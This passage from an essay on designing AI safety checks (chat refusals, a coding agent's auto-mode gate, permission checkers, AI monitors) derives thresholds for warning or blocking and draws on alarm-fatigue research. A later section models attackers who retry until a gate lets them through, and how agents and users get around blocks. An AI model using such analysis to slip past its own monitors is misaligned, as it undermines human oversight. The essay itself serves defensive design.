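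| Chat models | The user gets a refusal, a partial answer or a weaker model | The user gets a full answer | Other people: at worst, a mass killing | User: a lost or poorer answer | Sometimes, through verified access or another model | Firing, on the most dangerous subjects |
| Claude Code's auto mode | The agent has to find another way | The action runs, often unwatched | Developer: lost files or leaked data | Developer: usually one retry | Yes, by a retry or the user's approval | Firing in the first filter, silence after the second look |
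| Permission checkers in outside tests | The agent gets a refusal | A deletion or restart goes ahead | Colleagues: lost jobs and files | User: an unfinished task | Usually, by stating the permission clearly | Firing if there is no verdict; otherwise it varies |
| AI monitors | A reviewer gets the session to read | Nobody reads the session | Company or public: a fault or threat continues | Reviewer: minutes; sometimes a user: a police visit | Yes, until someone calls the police | Depends on how many cases reviewers can read |

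The error direction in the last column depends more on who suffers from a false alarm, and whether that person can correct it, than on whether the check warns or blocks. The verifier and Google's compiler both block, but they err in opposite directions. The cockpit alert and Google's review comments both warn, and they also err in opposite directions.

### When a warning is worth sending

A gate should block when the probability of harm, *p*, exceeds *B*/(*B* + *H*), where *B* is the loss from a false block and *H* is the loss from a miss. A warning needs a different formula because people can ignore it and a false one may waste only the time it takes to read.

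Let *w* be the cost of reading a false warning and *h* the chance that someone heeds a true one. Without a warning, the expected cost is *pH*. With a warning, it is

*p*(1 − *h*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*w*

The first part is the harm that happens anyway because nobody heeds the warning, and the second is the time wasted if the action was harmless. The warning is worth sending when it prevents more harm than it wastes time, so when *phH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*w*. Rearranging gives the rule:

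warn when *p* > *w* / (*w* + *hH*)

Suppose a warning takes ten seconds to read, a miss loses ten hours of work, and people heed 90% of true warnings. The check should then warn about any action with more than a 0.03% chance of being harmful, or about one in 3,200. If a false block wastes five minutes, a gate for the same actions should block only those with more than a 0.8% chance of being harmful. This is Rule B, under which a check can warn on little evidence but needs more to block.

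If people heed only 14% of true warnings, the threshold for warning rises to 0.2%, still well below the gate's. A warning should have a lower threshold than a gate whenever *w*/*h* is less than *B*. The harm from a miss affects both thresholds but cancels out when we compare them. In this example, *w*/*h* is 11 seconds at the higher heed rate and 71 seconds at the lower one, both less than *B*, which is five minutes.

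When auto mode wrongly blocks a command, the agent usually just tries something else. If that does less harm than taking ten seconds of the developer's time, the order reverses and the gate should fire more readily than a permission prompt, as in Rule A.

### How false warnings reduce the value of true ones

The formula treats each warning separately, with a fixed chance that someone will heed it. In practice, a person who has just dismissed 50 false warnings may dismiss the next one too, even if it is true.

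In weather forecasters' standard model, protecting against a storm costs *C*, an unprotected loss costs *L*, and a forecaster should warn when the probability of a storm exceeds *C*/*L*. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this model to Aesop's fable. Responding to an alarm costs the villagers $60, because six of them each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, and a wolf that takes three sheep costs them $600. The shepherd boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a wolf. Up to 90% of his alarms could then be false, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after about two false alarms.

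Roulston and Smith then assumed that people comply less as the forecaster lowers the threshold. With a *C*/*L* of 1% and users who are only moderately put off by false alarms, the best threshold was about 30%. Using that threshold instead of 1% cut the expected cost by more than half.

This supports restraint, but the gain was largest when confident forecasts were common. For rare events and users who strongly dislike false alarms, raising the threshold saved less than 5%, because few forecasts were certain enough for such users to act on. Most AI safety checks are meant to detect rare dangers, so a higher threshold may help them much less than a better detector would. Roulston and Smith also assumed how compliance changes with false alarms, and they describe the real relationship as poorly understood.

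Laboratory experiments give some idea of how often people act on warnings. In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant with an alarm they could not check. After practice, students acted on about 16% of alarms when one alarm in ten was right, and on nearly all of them when seven in ten were. Individual students differed widely. Among the 35 whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of alarms, but three acted on almost every one.

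The 138 students in an earlier experiment showed a simpler pattern. About 90% of them responded to roughly the same share of alarms as they expected to be true (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995, *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*).

People can ignore alarms without distrusting them. In *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey appear to analyse the same 56 students. They found the students' stated trust did not explain how their view of the alarm's accuracy affected their responses. Students who expected most alarms to be false could earn more by working on their other task. Urging such people to trust the alarm would probably achieve little unless the alarm became more accurate.

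Outside the laboratory, the evidence is more mixed. *Public health communications and alert fatigue* found that each extra message per week reduced health workers' odds of recalling a message's content by 41%. Ancker and colleagues linked more reminders to lower acceptance in their own data, but they also cite an influential review that found no relationship across studies between the number of drug alerts and the share doctors overrode. Comparing hospitals could easily hide an effect, since they differ in many other ways.

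Designers can also limit the damage from false warnings. In a second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students ignored far fewer alarms when they could check them against other data. Mackie (2023), in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, advises agencies that people usually respond just as well to the next warning if they understand why a false alarm happened. This applies more to a single false alarm than to a long series.

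### One set of actions, two settings

Suppose again that a coding agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. A check can run at a loose setting, which flags anything doubtful, or a tight one. For the loose setting, we use the error rates Anthropic measured for auto mode's fast filter alone, and for the tight setting, the rates it measured for the filter followed by reasoning.

| | Loose setting | Tight setting |
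|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught, on average | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| False alarms | 849 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are right | 1.1% | 17% |

The tight setting uses a higher threshold and also has the model reason longer about each flagged action. The miss rates come from only 52 real cases, so the difference between 9.3 and 8.3 is uncertain too.

If the check is a gate, the loose setting stops one more harmful action and about 809 more harmless ones. It is the better choice only if a miss is at least roughly 800 times as bad as a false block. That could be true for an agent with access to a customer database, but not for one that edits backed-up scratch files.

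If the check only warns, we also need to know how often people heed it. We assume that they heed 14% of true warnings at the loose setting and 90% at the tight one. The 14% is close to the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused. The loose setting detects more harmful actions than the tight one (9.3 against 8.3), but it prevents only about 1.3 of them (14% of 9.3), while the tight one prevents about 7.5 (90% of 8.3).

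These heed rates are only illustrative, and 90% is generous for warnings that are wrong five times in six. The testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, so reducing the number of warnings might not make people much more careful. The result depends on the rates we choose:

| Assumption about people | Heeded, loose | Heeded, tight | Harms prevented, loose | Harms prevented, tight |
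|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative rates | 14% | 90% | 1.3 | 7.5 |
| Testers' rates late and early in a session | 5% | 17% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Response rate matches the share of true warnings | 1.1% | 17% | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Equally careless at both settings | 14% | 14% | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Nearly as careful at the loose setting | 80% | 90% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Equally careful at both settings | 90% | 90% | 8.4 | 7.5 |

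The order reverses, and the loose setting prevents more harm, when its heed rate is more than about 89% of the tight setting's. This can happen even if people ignore most warnings. If they heed the same small share at both settings, the loose one prevents slightly more harm because it catches slightly more. But people also have to read about 809 extra false warnings, which would take over two hours at ten seconds each.

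Extra warnings can also make users pay less attention to the true ones. In the illustrative rates, moving from the tight setting to the loose one adds about 810 warnings and lowers the heed rate by 76 percentage points, or just under 0.1 points per warning if the fall is even. Since about eight true warnings are affected, each extra warning does about 0.8% as much harm as a miss. If a miss wastes ten hours, that harm is equivalent to losing nearly five minutes, compared with the ten seconds it takes to read the warning. On these assumptions, an extra warning is worth sending if it has at least about a 0.9% chance of being right, but only one in 780 of the extra warnings is right.

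The same two settings can support either rule. In the next table, losses are measured in false blocks, and reading a false warning counts as a hundredth of one.

| | Loose gate | Tight gate | Loose warning | Tight warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A miss costs 1,000; people heed 14% of loose warnings and 90% of tight ones | 1,509 | 1,740 | 8,701 | 2,530 |
| A miss costs 100; people heed 90% of either | 915 | 210 | 168 | 253 |

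The gate should be loose and the warning tight in the first row, as under Rule A, and the reverse in the second, as under Rule B. Rule A will seem obvious to someone who works on severe dangers and has watched colleagues click through prompts, while Rule B will seem just as obvious to someone whose colleagues read their warnings and who mostly deals with complaints about false blocks.

The table also helps in choosing between warning and blocking. The loose gate has the lowest loss in the first row, and the loose warning in the second. When misses are very harmful and people have stopped reading warnings, replacing the warnings with a gate can do more good than adjusting them.

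### The argument step by step

The calculation illustrates a more general claim, that the cautious error for a check depends on what the check does when it fires and on what people take its silence to mean. The argument for it has five steps:

1. No practical check avoids both kinds of error, so a designer has to prefer one when the check is unsure.
2. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the check does. The same match between two drugs can cost a doctor a few seconds or leave a patient without treatment for three days.
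3. The harm from a miss depends on who else is looking. An air traffic controller who watches the screen anyway may catch what the alert missed, but a developer who takes silence to mean that all is well won't.
4. When a check warns people, its error rates affect how they respond, both to its warnings and to its silence.
5. A conservative check errs in the direction that does less damage. Its designer therefore can't choose that direction from the detector's accuracy alone, or just from knowing whether it warns or blocks.

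The third step changes the calculation. If a reviewer would catch half of the harmful actions that a gate lets through, a miss does half as much harm on average. The loose gate is then worthwhile only if an uncaught harmful action is about 1,600 times as bad as a false block, instead of 800. If the reviewer starts to trust the gate and stops looking, the figure falls back to 800.

The evidence is weakest for the fourth step, because we don't know how much responses change outside the laboratory. But the conclusion doesn't depend on a strong cry-wolf effect. Even if people heeded every warning equally, the thresholds for warning and blocking would differ whenever reading a false warning does more or less harm than being wrongly blocked.

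### Outputs between a warning and a block

Many checks neither simply warn nor simply block, and their names can mislead. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* counts even a pre-filled dose as a kind of alert, and uses "hard stop" for an alert that prescribers can pass once they respond. In *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a hard stop prevents a dangerous order, though sometimes the prescriber can still place it by taking a significant further step. A designer who copied a threshold from one hospital's "hard stops" to another's could make a serious mistake.

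It is better to measure what the check's output does. Let *h* be the share of flagged harmful actions the output stops, and *c* the average loss it causes when the action is harmless, including cases where someone needlessly gives up the action. The check should fire when *p* exceeds *c*/(*c* + *hH*). For a block, *h* is 1 and *c* is *B*, which gives the gate formula. For a simple warning, *c* is *w*. The near-complete stop in Philadelphia falls between a block and a simple warning, since clinicians gave up 57% of the orders it stopped.

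A check can also use several outputs, for example by staying silent about low risks, warning about moderate ones and blocking high ones. Blocking is better than warning when

*p* > (*B* − *w*) / (*B* − *w* + (1 − *h*)*H*)

With the earlier figures of ten seconds for a false warning, five minutes for a false block and ten hours for a miss, a check whose warnings people heed 90% of the time should warn when the risk is between 0.03% and 7.5% and block above that. If people heed only 14% of warnings, it should warn between 0.2% and 0.9%. As people heed fewer warnings, the check should warn about fewer low risks and block more of the higher ones. When the heed rate falls to about 3%, warning is never the best choice.

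### Costs that are hard to compare

Nobody can say exactly how many refused biology questions are as bad as one death from a biological weapon, but the calculation often doesn't need an exact answer. If the loose gate is worthwhile only when a miss is at least 800 times as bad as a false block, a designer can ask whether the true ratio is clearly higher or lower than that. People who put it at 5,000 and 50,000 disagree by a factor of ten but should choose the same setting.

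The objection is stronger when the two errors harm different people. Adding up the harm can hide that nearly all the false blocks fall on toxicologists, or that a needless police visit frightens someone who never agreed to the monitoring. The formula can't settle whether that is fair, but it can make the trade-off visible so that the people affected can argue about it.

A warning can also give a probability instead of a yes or no. Roulston and Smith note that a forecaster who gives only a yes-or-no warning has to make assumptions about users' costs, whereas a probability lets users apply their own. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, cite studies in which probabilities improved people's decisions, although not as much as they could have. Leaving the decision to the user makes sense for a farmer who knows what a lost crop is worth, but not for a chat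 model's user who might be planning the harm.

### Attackers who repeat what works

The calculation assumes that harmful actions arrive at a steady rate and that the check misses a fixed share, but an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, an attacker would need on average about 6 attempts to get past the tight gate and 15 for the loose one. Loosening the gate would therefore delay a persistent attacker but not stop one.

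The delay is useful if something else happens in the meantime, such as the system calling a person after three blocks in a row. In that case, an attacker who makes only harmful attempts has a 43% chance of getting past the tight gate before the call, the same as the retrying agent in the earlier example, but only a 19% chance of getting past the loose one. An attacker who learns from each refusal would succeed more often. Yang and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to a checker's decisions, so their error rates don't show how well the checkers would resist such attackers.

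Attackers are a reason to lower the threshold, limit attempts or, where possible, require proof. But a check that fires more often isn't always safer against them, because they can set off so many false alarms that reviewers stop looking. Anthropic warns that the 7% miss rate from its tests with artificial attacks is not the rate on ordinary work, so a company needs separate estimates for accidents and attacks.

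### Checks that users switch off

A gate prevents nothing once a user turns it off, just as a warning prevents nothing when a user ignores it. If nobody disables the tight gate but more than about 11% of users disable the loose one, the loose gate stops fewer harmful actions overall, even though it catches more for each user who keeps it.

This is a realistic danger. In June 2026, the share of Claude Code users who had written their own rules to allow shell commands was rising by about one percentage point a week. *General practitioner and nurse practitioner attitudes towards electronic reminders in primary care* reports that recording hay fever in a patient's notes could trigger an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some over-sensitive reminders later disappeared from the practices' systems.

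Rule A's advice to let a gate fire freely therefore works best where users can't remove the gate, as with the kernel's verifier, or where a false block hardly disturbs them. According to Anthropic, the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because permission prompts were pushing engineers to bypass checks altogether. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May had included a block. The engineers apparently tolerated the blocks, probably because the agent usually handled them.

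### Questions for a designer

The order matters, because an early answer can make the later questions unnecessary.

1. **Would better information reduce both errors?** If the check doesn't know who owns a file or what the user has permitted, supply that before adjusting any threshold.
2. **What happens if the check says nothing?** Find out whether anyone else will look before the harm occurs, and whether they will keep looking once they trust the check.
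3. **Who suffers when it fires wrongly?** Make sure that this person will notice and has a quick way to correct the mistake. If not, count the full cost of the delay.
4. **How common is the danger in real use?** Use that base rate to work out how many false alarms each setting adds for every extra harmful case it catches.
5. **Is a miss worse than that many false alarms?** For a gate, the answer settles the choice between the settings. If the two errors fall on different people, ask both groups.
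6. **Do people heed the warnings?** Insert some harmless test cases that look dangerous, at each setting, and measure how many people stop. Count the time they spend on false warnings as well.
7. **Is a warning the right output at all?** If the cost of reading a false warning, divided by the heed rate, exceeds the cost of a false block, the check should block or stay silent.
8. **Could someone be trying to get past it?** If so, estimate the chance of success over many attempts, and decide what should happen after repeated blocks.
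9. **Can users turn it off?** Track how many do, and include the harm that the check no longer prevents for them.
10. **What should happen when the check gives no verdict?** Decide this separately for each kind of action.
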